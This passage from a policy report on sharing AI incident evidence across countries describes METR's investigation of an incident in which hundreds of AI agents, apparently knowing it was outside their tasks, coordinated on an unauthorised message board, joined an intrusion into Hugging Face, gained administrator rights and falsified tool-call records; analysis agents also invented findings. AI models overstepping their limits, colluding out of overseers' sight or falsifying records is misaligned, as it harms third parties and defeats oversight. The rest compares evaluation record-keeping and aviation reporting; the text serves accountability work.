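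### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the evaluation organisation METR proposed that companies systematically log such behaviour and investigate the most serious cases in depth, as The Decoder reports. METR then had the chance to try such an investigation, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research found in six days at OpenAI's offices.

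OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, with raw reasoning traces, and 1.2 million entries from an unauthorised message board the agents had used. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

The terms of METR's investigation were narrower than a public authority would want. OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July 2026, and agreed with METR on seven questions about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or how far the intrusion went. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the investigation. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed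 only 30 in the public version. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

METR still established that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. The reasoning traces showed that agents joined even though they had identified the attack as outside their assigned tasks, and nobody could have learned this from Hugging Face's server logs.

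METR also tested whether its evidence was complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and searching the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that it had only a little over 90% of that activity because individual transcripts had gaps. An authority could use the same method wherever two records cover the same events.

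The choice of transcripts affected the findings. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit it added a set of 1,196, chosen because the agents had used the message board. METR learned only on that visit that "PHASEONE", which it had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent. A company that hands over only entries that look relevant may mislead an investigator without intending to, so the record should explain how the company selected them.

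METR's account of its limitations also shows which records would have settled more.

| Gap | Effect on the investigation | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Individual actions had no times | METR reconstructed approximate times and checked its method against 20 exact ones | A timestamp on every action |
| Resets of the agents' computing environments erased recent activity, and some transcripts ended early | Most transcripts had small gaps, and METR could not explain why many agents stopped at once early on 12 July | Immediate copies stored elsewhere, and a log of every reset and shutdown |
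| Agents had falsified some tool calls in about 7% of transcripts | METR found only small, obvious tests but could not rule out subtler cases | A separate log of executed commands, out of the agents' reach |
| OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights | METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but could not exclude it | Earlier copies with outside timestamps |
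| OpenAI had locked away the main model | METR could not question it or rerun its tasks | Supervised access to the preserved model |

The falsified tool calls are the clearest example of why a valid hash chain is not enough. In one transcript, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST" because a different command had run in its place, yet a hash chain built from that transcript would have passed every check.

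OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This may well have been the right decision for safety. Ezell and colleagues suggest on-site access programmes for severe incidents, which might let an investigator run a few tests without returning the model to general use.

METR also had more evidence than its staff could read. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so METR left much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. These agents missed a large amount of data in an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR did not catch them lying but is not confident that it would have noticed if they had. It also thinks the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without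 them. When software does this much of the analysis, the evidence record should include the software's version, its instructions and the passages behind each finding, so that another authority can repeat the work with a different model.

METR also says it worried that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. A foreign authority would therefore have good reason to ask for the underlying data as well as the report.

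OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* came out on the same day. OpenAI had hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, and METR's work had informed OpenAI's analysis. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of METR's work. Where the two reports agree, they may be relying on the same OpenAI records. Evidence from Hugging Face is a more useful check. For example, Hugging Face reported cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts METR analysed support that date.

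## Recording test results so that another country can check them

An incident log records what a system did on one occasion. To learn how often M-7 mishandles units, and whether the developer's fix worked, the ministry in the child's country would want results of tests from before and after the overdose. Laboratories abroad may have run some of those tests, and a score is hard to trust without details of how the test was run. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the language model LLaMA 65B, which has scored both 63.7% and 48.8% on MMLU, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) made up of exam questions. The testers ran the same model but used different software to give it the questions.

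### What a test record has to contain

A second laboratory needs to know what the first one did to interpret its result, and also needs the same tasks and access to the same model to repeat the test. The table lists what a record should contain. Most of the list follows *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for independent testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together government AI institutes from nine countries and the EU.

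| Item | What to record | Why another laboratory needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and access | Exact version, the company hosting it, whether testers saw only outputs or also the model's internals, whether safeguards were on | Two hosts can run the same model with different capabilities, for instance if one compresses it |
| Task set | Version, which tasks the testers used, and which they practised on | Adjusting prompts on the tasks that produce the final score can inflate it |
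| Prompts and settings | Full text, temperature, reasoning effort, length limits, and versions tried and dropped | An unsuitable prompt can hide an ability |
| Tools | Each tool and any internet access | An agent might look up the answers online |
| Attempts | Number per task and how the testers combined them | The best of ten attempts differs from the average |
| Scoring rule | What counts as a pass, including partial success | Testers may disagree about a half-finished task |
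| Grader | A person, a program or a model, with its version, its instructions and its agreement with people on a sample | Graders make mistakes, often in one direction |
| Raw transcripts | Every input and output of the tested model and of any model that graded it | Another laboratory can grade the answers again without running the model |
| Uncertainty | The margin of error and how the testers calculated it | A small gap may be due to chance |

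This guidance covers automated tests that use existing task sets. It does not cover tests of agents or attempts to break a model's safeguards, although it suggests that many of the practices apply to agents too. The gap is significant because agents caused most of the incidents that governments argued about in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says network members plan to give agents particular attention in further guidance.

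Publishing everything in the table would sometimes be dangerous. According to the same page, the Canadian institute holds that evaluators should state their aims and methods clearly but withhold sensitive details, such as test questions about biological weapons or successful ways around safeguards. Published tasks can also end up in the training data of later models and inflate their scores. A laboratory could mark the tasks as withheld and publish a hash of them. An authority that receives the tasks in confidence could then confirm that they are the ones used in the test.

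### Why two institutes might report 31% and 38%

Suppose two institutes each test the same version of M-7 on the same 200 difficult dosing problems. The first reports that the model solved 62 (31%) and the second that it solved 76 (38%). If the ministry wrongly thought the second test came after the developer's fix, it might take the difference for an improvement.

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the model's true success rate, since 200 problems are only a sample of those it could face. For a success rate p on n tasks, the usual approximation is:

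p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

This gives 31% ± 6.4 points for the first institute and 38% ± 6.7 points for the second. If each institute had drawn its own 200 problems, the interval for the difference would be 7 ± 9.3 points, which includes zero, so chance could easily explain the gap.

Suppose two institutes test a model on the same 200 problems, and it solves 31% in the first institute's test and 38% in the second's. Because the problems were the same, a ministry checking these results should compare them problem by problem. If the model solved 21 problems only in the second test and 7 only in the first, the standard error of the difference is √(28 − 14²/200) / 200, or 2.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from 1.9 to 12.1 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. If the two numbers were 50 and 36 instead, the scores would still be 31% and 38%,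 but the interval would include zero. The ministry can't tell these cases apart without the result for each problem.

A different number of attempts could produce the whole gap. If M-7 always solves 34 of the 200 problems, never solves 110, and solves each of the other 56 half the time, then with one attempt per problem it solves 34 + 56 × 0.5 = 62 on average (31%). If the second institute allows two attempts and counts a problem as solved when either succeeds, the average is 34 + 56 × 0.75 = 76 (38%). Ten attempts would raise it to about 90 (45%).

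The grader could also cause the difference. Suppose both institutes allow one attempt and M-7 correctly solves the same 62 problems each time. If the second institute's grader accepts 14 of the 138 wrong answers, about one in ten, the institute will report 38% instead of 31%.

With a good record, the ministry could test both explanations by recalculating the second institute's score from first attempts only and by running one grader on both sets of transcripts. If the number of attempts explains the difference, neither percentage is wrong. A parent asks DoseHelp once, so 31% is the better guide to what parents will experience. The score after many attempts may be more useful for testing whether criminals could misuse a model, because criminals can keep trying.

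### The joint testing exercises

Government institutes have had the same problems. The International Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name after a meeting in San Diego, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. NIST (2026) dates that meeting to December 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts three published joint exercises as of November 2026, the latest from July 2025.

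The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the network's first joint testing exercise. The US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model, on school maths problems, reading comprehension and questions in 14 languages. All three gave the model eight worked maths examples and had it reason step by step, yet their maths scores differed by more than five percentage points. They shared code and logs, read the transcripts together, and found that they had set different limits on the length of the reasoning and used different methods to extract the final answer. After they corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the US score of 96.4%.

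The corrected table still does not explain the margin in the UK score of 94.8 ± 0.6. The margin is probably one standard error, which would be about 0.6 points on the benchmark's 1,319 questions. A 95% interval would then be about ±1.2 points, twice as wide as a reader might assume.

Nine members took part in the second exercise: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. The exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Its report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), has separate chapters on nine languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Malay.

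*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the third exercise, in which the same nine members tested AI agents. Singapore led one half, which gave two agents 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. The institutes translated these tasks from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. In the other half, the UK, EU and Australian institutes gave two open models 119 hacking puzzles from the Cybench and Intercode benchmarks, with ten attempts at each. They then changed one setting at a time.

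The table shows how differences in method affected results in the first and third exercises.

| Difference | Exercise | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts for reading comprehension | First | Scores of 73.3 (UK), 77.5 (Singapore) and 82.7 (US), which had spent longer refining its prompt |
| Grading by a model or by people | Third, fraud and leaks | They disagreed on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the language and the grading model |
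| One attempt or several | Third, hacking | Of Intercode's 79 puzzles, one model solved 45, and the other 39, on some attempts but not all |
| Temperature raised from 0.55 to 1.15 | Third, hacking | One model's average Intercode score fell by about 39%, while the other was much less sensitive |
| Token limit doubled to 5 million | Third, hacking | Almost no improvement |
| Python tool removed | Third, hacking | Slightly lower scores, but one model used 120 times as many tokens on Intercode |

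Disagreement over grading is far larger than the 7% of answers on which the two institutes differed in the M-7 example. In some tasks an agent began a harmful request, then paused to ask a question. Human graders failed the agent for starting, while some grading models passed it because it had not finished. The models were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct the error.

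Seah and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find that most settings had no significant effect on success in the hacking tests. Temperature, however, mattered for one model and not for the other, probably because the second model had additional settings that limited its randomness. A laboratory could not have known beforehand which settings it could safely leave out of its record.

Errors in the tests affected results too. One puzzle's instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Nobody could have found that error from the average score. The published report explains the methods well but identifies the models only by letters, so an outside laboratory could not repeat the tests from it.

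Some members could not easily have repeated the tests. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote fraud tasks and translated and annotated test data for the third exercise, but Adan and colleagues found no documentation of it running a model. A country with little computing power could still use raw transcripts to check another country's grading, but it would depend on others for new tests.

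### Machine-readable formats for results

In the first exercise, experts from three institutes met weekly to sort out differences on a few benchmarks. Authorities could not do that for hundreds of reports, so they need formats that let software compare the reports.

Inspect, the UK AISI's open-source testing software, already produces detailed logs. It saves them in a compact format by default, or in JSON, and UK AISI's *Log Files* explains that both formats load into the same structure. According to UK AISI's *inspect log*, users can convert between the formats, read only the summary at the top of a large log, and print the full schema. For the hacking tests, UK AISI also suggested code that translated different companies' messages and tool calls into Inspect's format. Transluce has written a converter to import Inspect logs into Docent, its own tool for analysing transcripts. But other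 institutes use other software, such as Moonshot, the platform on which Singapore ran its part of the third exercise.

Batzner and colleagues' shared schema, published in 2026, is meant to work with any evaluation software. Each record covers one test run and has sections for who produced the result, which model they tested, the settings and the scores. An optional file holds the individual answers. Converters can turn logs from Inspect and two other widely used programs, HELM and lm-eval-harness, into this format. By May 2026, the public collection held results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks. Its contributors come mostly from universities and companies. Researchers have used it to study when benchmarks become too easy to be useful.

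The individual answers are probably the most useful part of a test record for checking the results. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared each answer with the official record. On one benchmark, a model's official answers were all blank and scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers that scored low. An authority that saw only the averages might have attributed the difference to chance.

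However, the collection is of limited use to regulators as evidence. The schema file on Hugging Face makes only six top-level fields compulsory, and these do not include the test settings. Averaged across the 31 source formats, only 23% of records give the temperature and 27% identify the platform that ran the model. The short list of compulsory fields makes sense for collecting old results, most of which would not otherwise qualify. An authority could adopt the same schema for new tests and require the remaining fields, much as the OECD lets other bodies make more of its incident fields compulsory.

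### How other fields get foreign test reports accepted

Even a complete record does not show that the laboratory is competent. Food, chemical and engineering laboratories deal with this through accreditation, which works in four steps:

1. A laboratory demonstrates to its national accreditation body that it meets ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories.
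2. The accreditation body approves it for particular kinds of test. UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, words its certificates to cover a "defined scope", so approval to measure lead in water would not extend to finding salmonella in chicken.
3. Accreditation bodies from other countries evaluate that body against another standard, ISO/IEC 17011.
4. Bodies that pass join a mutual recognition arrangement and treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. An authority abroad can then accept the laboratory's report without repeating the test.

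The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran this arrangement for many years. ILAC's *Update from the Secretariat* reports 121 signatories representing 122 economies. Global Accreditation Cooperation replaced ILAC on 1 January 2026 and combined ILAC's arrangement with a similar one for certification, according to UKAS's *Using the ILAC MRA Mark*. Laboratories can keep using the ILAC mark for now.

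Laboratories also have to keep showing that their results are reliable. In *Commitment to Quality*, New Mexico State University's food safety laboratory says it audits itself, verifies its methods and takes part in external proficiency tests, in which several laboratories typically analyse the same sample and compare results. *Testing (excluding medical examinations)*, from the French accreditation body Cofrac, lists separate standards for organisations that run proficiency tests and for those that produce reference materials, which are samples whose properties are already known.

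AI testing has early versions of some of these things. The first joint exercise worked much like a proficiency test, because three laboratories measured the same model and then explained why their results differed. An open model that nobody alters could serve as a reference material, whereas a commercial model may change or disappear. But AI has no regular proficiency programme, and few of its tests have a known error rate across laboratories. BSI (2025) won accreditation to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI, but the ministry could not learn from such a certificate how often M-7 gets a dose wrong.

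Another weakness is that testers may not be independent of the developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests by the developers or by firms they choose. Government institutes also run tests, but developers do have a conflict of interest when they test their own systems or choose who tests them. The federation proposes a US clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. More than 100 signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) want evaluators to refuse any payment that depends on their findings and to disclose what access they had. Singapore has proposed a baseline set of safety tests and, eventually, an accreditation mechanism, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty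 AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

### Would a fixed format freeze immature methods?

Testing methods are changing quickly, and a format agreed today could lock in the faults of current methods. A form designed for multiple-choice questions would have had no place to record an agent's tool calls. Laboratories might also prefer tests that fit the form, even when another test would reveal more about a risk.

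A format can standardize how testers describe a method without standardizing the method itself. Batzner and colleagues number each version of their schema, so later versions can add fields without anyone rewriting old records. The schema also has a field where laboratories can record unusual details. The network's guidance likewise standardizes only some parts of testing. Under it, testers should score answers in the same way whenever they compare models, but they can vary prompts and settings when the aim is to find out what a model can do at its best.

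This answers only part of the objection. Batzner and colleagues concede that their schema only partly supports tests with images, tests with several agents and ratings based on human preferences, so testers who use those methods will find it harder to share results. The objection is stronger against accreditation, which does require a stable method that an assessor can check. Countries could agree on a record format now and limit accreditation to the few tests that different laboratories can already repeat with similar results. School maths tests might qualify today, but the fraud tests would not, because graders disagreed on up to 41% of tasks.

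## Aviation: how a worldwide reporting format works

Aviation has kept a common record format for decades while its technology changed. Countries have investigated air accidents under shared rules since the 1950s. These rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, updates them. Accident investigations produce a few detailed records. Aviation also collects a very large number of short reports, some compulsory and some confidential, on less serious events.

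### One accident, five countries

Suppose a Spanish airline leases an Airbus A320 registered in Ireland. The company responsible for the design is in France, and the final assembly took place in Germany. The aircraft runs off a wet runway in Morocco, and a passenger breaks a leg.

ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024) classes this as an accident because the passenger has a "serious injury". That term covers a hospital stay of more than 48 hours that begins within seven days of the injury, a fracture of any bone except simple fractures of fingers, toes or nose, and four other listed conditions. An official in any country can apply the test to a medical file. With such a rule, DoseHelp's regulator and the foreign ministry could settle whether the overdose was serious by checking how long the child stayed in hospital. If no one had been hurt and the A320 had not been damaged, the event would probably have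 been a "serious incident", which the annex distinguishes from an accident only by its result.

Morocco is the state of occurrence, so it must notify the other four countries. It must also notify ICAO because the aircraft weighs more than 2,250 kg. The notification has 13 items, including the aircraft's manufacturer, model, registration and serial number, the operator, the time and place, the number of people hurt, and a contact the others can reach at any time. Morocco must send the information it has without waiting for the rest. The registration and serial number make it easy to match two reports about this aircraft, whereas the compulsory fields of the OECD's AI form don't make matching this easy.

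Ireland (the state of registry), Spain (operator), France (design) and Germany (manufacture) must then send Morocco any relevant information they hold. Each may also appoint an accredited representative, normally an official investigator, who takes part in the investigation and can bring advisers. This lets people who know the aircraft contribute while Morocco stays in charge of the investigation.

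IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a guide from the airlines' trade association, sets out most of the timetable.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Morocco notifies the other countries and ICAO | "With a minimum of delay" |
| The others send information and name any representatives | As soon as possible |
| Preliminary report | 30 days |
| Comments on the draft final report | 30 days after Morocco sends the draft, or 60 on request |
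| Final report | 12 months, if possible |
| Interim statement, if the final report is late | Each anniversary of the accident |
| Data report to ICAO | As soon as practicable after the investigation |

Morocco may mark the preliminary report it sends to ICAO as confidential, according to a 2016 ICAO fact sheet. The current annex recommends publishing a written version within 30 days if the accident attracts a lot of public attention. The final report has four parts: factual information, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations. If Morocco rejects another country's comments on the draft, it should append them to the final report.

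The annex also lets Ireland ask in writing to take over if Morocco neither investigates nor delegates the investigation. After Ireland, the right to ask passes to Spain, France and Germany, in that order. If Morocco does not answer within 30 days, the country that asked should go ahead with the information it has. But it gains no right to enter Morocco or see evidence there, so an uncooperative government can still block much of the investigation.

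### How the accident becomes a database record

Morocco also codes the event so that people can count runway accidents without reading every final report. ICAO's Accident/Incident Data Reporting system (ADREP) provides the taxonomy, and ICAO's *Taxonomy* lists its main parts. A full record of the A320 event might look like this.

| Part of the record | What it covers | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Class, date, place and category | Accident, 9 February 2026, Morocco, runway excursion |
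| Aircraft | Manufacturer and model | Airbus A320 |
| Phase | Stage of the flight | Landing |
| Events | What happened, in order | Touched down late, then left the runway |
| Descriptive factors | What was present or went wrong in each event | Standing water, late braking |
| Explanatory factors | Why | Tired crew, unclear company rules for wet runways |

The data report that Morocco must send to ICAO needs only seven fields: the class, date, place, aircraft, phase, category and type of event. Factors that explain the event are recorded in addition to these. A similar structure, with a short core and extensions, would suit AI incidents. Because the format separates events from explanations, Morocco can report what happened before anyone agrees on why.

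European authorities enter such records in ECCAIRS, software that the European Commission developed around ADREP. The version in ICAO's *ADREP 2000 taxonomy* (2010) runs to 235 pages, and each field has a number and a definition. Field 4, for example, is the elevation of an aerodrome, defined as the height of the highest point of its landing area above mean sea level. Because the number identifies the field, Spanish and Polish analysts can use labels in their own languages without changing what the record means. In ICAO's *ECCAIRS 4.2.8*, events form a hierarchy of four levels, and an analyst can stop at any of them. Someone who knows only that there was a problem with the brakes can record that and add the details later.

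Written rules cover events that fit two categories. According to ICAO, the team that maintains the occurrence categories decided in 2011 how analysts should code an event in which an unmanned aircraft loses its data link and strays off course. Analysts should code it as a loss of control, unless a faulty component caused the lost link, in which case they should code only the component failure. The rules have version numbers, so a later reader can find out which version applied.

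A study group also reviews how countries have classified accidents to larger aeroplanes. Thormodsson (2026), in *Update from ICAO Accident Investigation Section*, counts 47 members from 18 countries and five international organisations, and an earlier ICAO paper says that Boeing and Airbus take part. AI incident databases have editors, but no comparable group reviews different governments' classifications and settles the doubtful ones. Such a group may be the most useful part of the aviation system to copy for reducing the disagreements in classification that researchers keep finding in AI records.

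The taxonomy's size is a disadvantage. Furuta, Okano and colleagues note that its developers wrote ADREP for trained analysts rather than pilots. Australia's investigators use a three-level scheme that has the same general structure but fewer categories. ATSB's *Occurrence category taxonomy and terminology* says that simple coding greatly improves the quality of the data. The Australian scheme includes only categories that are common or important.

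### Compulsory reports of lesser events

Investigators cannot look into every cracked panel or misheard instruction. In the EU, Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance staff and others to report a long list of occurrences that may pose a significant risk. They must report within 72 hours of becoming aware of an occurrence, and their employer then has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. If the employer finds a safety risk, it must send the authority a first analysis within 30 days and, in principle, final results within three months. National authorities store the reports in databases that feed the European Central Repository.

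The legal list and the ADREP categories do not match exactly, so analysts need a crosswalk. Poland's civil aviation authority, ULC (2024), publishes one, which had to be compiled line by line even though the field has one law, one taxonomy and one piece of software. For the single legal item "incorrect fuel type or contaminated fuel", it lists four codes, depending on whether the fault was in the fuel loaded, the bowser or the storage tank. For the broader heading "aircraft preparation", it notes that no general code exists.

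Since 2023, EU authorities have also had to grade each occurrence under a common risk classification scheme. An analyst assesses how bad an accident the event could plausibly have become, then how close it came to that accident, judging by the safety barriers that were still in place. If two full airliners pass 50 metres apart because a pilot happened to look up, the event would score very high even though nobody was harmed. AI incident forms mostly grade the harm that happened, so they capture little about the seriousness of a near miss. A two-part score would help, but analysts would first need an agreed list of barriers for AI systems, such as sandboxes, monitors and human approval, and a rough estimate of how often each one fails.

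### Confidential reports to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives these events as the origin of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976.

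The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA's reason, that people would not trust a system run by the agency that enforces the rules. NASA says it also bars its analysts from having continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

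1. NASA stamps it with the date and time, and two analysts screen it within five working days. If it describes a serious hazard, they send an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it.
2. Analysts put a broad category on every report and combine reports of the same event into one record.
3. They choose some reports for full analysis, code these with the system's own taxonomy, and may telephone the reporter with questions.
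4. They remove everything that could identify anyone. The strip with the reporter's name goes back to the reporter as proof of filing, and NASA keeps no copy.
5. After a final check the coded record enters a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

Step 4 protects people well, but it also prevents anyone from checking the record later. NASA does not try to verify the reports either (NASA, *Expect the Unexpected*, 2026). An ASRS record is good evidence that a problem may exist, but it does not reliably show what happened on a particular flight.

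Pilots get something in return for filing. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) promises not to use the reports for enforcement. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it may still find the pilot at fault, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent
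- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years
- the pilot can prove that they sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it

The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA passes those reports on with the names still attached, sending accident reports to the FAA and the accident investigators, and reports of crimes to the FAA and the Justice Department. The protection is therefore limited to honest mistakes that did not lead to an accident, which nobody would otherwise hear about.

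The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in the whole of 2023. NASA wrote in April 2026 that it generally received more than 10,000 a month and had received over 2.3 million in all, although its figures for February and April 2026 were slightly lower, at 8,846 and 9,881. In its 2025 *Supporting Statement*, NASA expected about 126,000 aviation reports a year, of which airlines would forward 107,100 (85%) from their own reporting systems as data files. The contract costs around $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report, which does not cover a close reading of each one. The director told InvestigateWest some years ago that only 20% got full processing.

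### Why other countries trust the records

ICAO's rules require airliners to carry flight recorders, which collect data whether or not the crew or the airline wants them to. After an accident, the lead investigator has unrestricted control of the recorders. A country without a suitable laboratory should use another country's. Any country that holds data from the recorders must hand it over without delay and keep it confidential unless the investigating state agrees to release it. By contrast, OpenAI controlled the evidence when METR investigated the Hugging Face breach.

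Investigators also have to stay out of arguments about blame. Under ICAO's rules, their sole objective is to prevent accidents, and they must work separately from any court case. The investigation authority must be independent of the aviation regulator, whose mistakes may have contributed to the accident. If police and investigators both want the flight recorder, the annex suggests that a court official carry it to the laboratory so that the court keeps custody.

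Some records get special protection, including cockpit voice recordings, witness statements, medical details, investigators' opinions and drafts of the final report. The investigating country may release them for purposes other than the investigation only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. These limits exist because people might stop talking to investigators if their words could be used in court.

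An airline cannot use this protection to hide evidence by giving it to investigators. Anyone who wants a document has to ask its original source first, and investigators should keep copies rather than originals where they can. A court has the same access to an airline's maintenance log after an accident as before it. For AI companies, this suggests protecting what engineers tell an investigator while leaving server logs open to ordinary legal demands. How far the law would allow this is a separate matter, as are safe harbours for AI reports.

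Countries have not fully implemented these rules. In October 2020 they had on average put into effect only 42% of the requirement to coordinate with the courts while keeping the inquiries separate, according to an audit figure on SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site. Courts also use final reports, which are not among the protected records. An ICAO workshop discussed how to prevent this and cited *Rogers v Hoyle*, in which the English Court of Appeal allowed a family to rely on an official accident report in a negligence claim.

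### The dispute over Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

Investigators can disagree even when they have good evidence and a common format. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed soon after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Ethiopia was the state of occurrence, registry and operator, and the United States was the state of design and manufacture. French investigators read the recorders at Ethiopia's request, so all three countries worked from the same data.

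Ethiopian, US and French investigators agreed that a sensor on the nose gave false readings and that a flight-control program called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. In its final report, published in December 2022, nearly four years after the crash, Ethiopia blamed the false readings on electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production. The US National Transportation Safety Board said the evidence indicated that an object, most likely a bird, had hit the sensor. It also thought Ethiopia had paid too little attention to how the crew responded, and the French investigators published similar criticism.

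Each side had an interest in how the sensor failure was explained. The Ethiopian state owned the airline, while an American company had built the aircraft and an American agency had certified it. An outsider would want to know about these interests, although they do not show who was right. The American explanation seems better supported.

The procedure for recording disagreement also went wrong. The US board had asked Ethiopia to append the board's comments to the report, and complained that the report only linked to an outdated version. The board then published the current comments itself. Anyone can now read both accounts, see that they share the same recorder data, and find where they disagree. A common format for AI incidents could make this possible by giving each country involved a field for dissent, attached to the finding it disputes. If the developer's government and the child's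 government disagreed about why M-7 got the dose wrong, a third country would at least know what they disagreed about.

### How well it works

Many investigations never produce a public report. *Infographic* (2026), from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, cites an IATA review that found completed reports for only 63% of 203 accidents from 2019 to 2023. FlightGlobal's *ICAO indicates improving trend in timeliness and availability of investigation reports* suggests that the share is rising.

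The gaps also make the statistics less reliable. IATA puts an accident in the category "other end state" when it lacks the information to classify it, and some accidents have stayed there for years while the final report is pending. IATA (2026) reports that most of these since 2018 have involved African airlines. Africa therefore has the least complete data, although the data would be most valuable there because the region has the highest accident rate.

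One cause of missing reports is lack of practice. Accidents fell from one for every 268,703 flights in 2005 to one for every 760,000 in 2025, according to IATA, which argues that many countries have lost the capacity to investigate because they so rarely need it. Another cause is politics. The law firm DAC Beachcroft finds that accidents in conflict zones or with suspected hostile acts make up a disproportionate share of those that never get a full public report, and that inquiries can slow down when a state body is implicated. In March 2026 ICAO adopted an amendment with guidance for such conflicts of interest. For instance, a country may hand the investigation to another state or invite observers. The amendment does not take effect until November 2028.

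Countries can also depart from the rules if they notify ICAO of the difference. EU members do this jointly, based on a written proposal from the Commission, according to a decision by the Council of the EU (2026). Some variations are small. For example, the annex leaves the "competent authority" that decides whether to release protected records open, and South Africa's Civil Aviation Regulations' *Protection of accident and incident investigation records* (2011) gives that decision to a court. AI incident reporting could immediately borrow the idea of a list of filed differences, with each country publishing which fields of a common form it omits or defines in its own way. Such a list may be incomplete, however, because a country that ignores a rule may well not report that it does.

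The large databases of minor events have different weaknesses. Regulation 376/2014 requires authorities to check that stored records are consistent with the original reports, presumably because they often were not. Counts from the European repository can also lack detail. The EU's aviation safety agency found 1,866 incidents related to maintenance over five years, nine of them serious, but its 2017 review did not break down which parts of maintenance had gone wrong. Similarly, a US government audit found that thin data on causes made it hard to analyse runway incursions beyond a single airport, according to AVweb's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025*.

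Nobody knows how much goes unreported, because an unreported event leaves no record to count. In April 2026 mechanics filed 281 of the 9,881 ASRS reports, or less than 3%, while airline and air taxi pilots filed half. Mechanics may see fewer reportable events than pilots do, but they may also report a smaller share of them. The number of reports can rise because flying has become more dangerous, because people trust the reporting system more, or just because an airline has set up a new data link.

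### How far the comparison with AI holds

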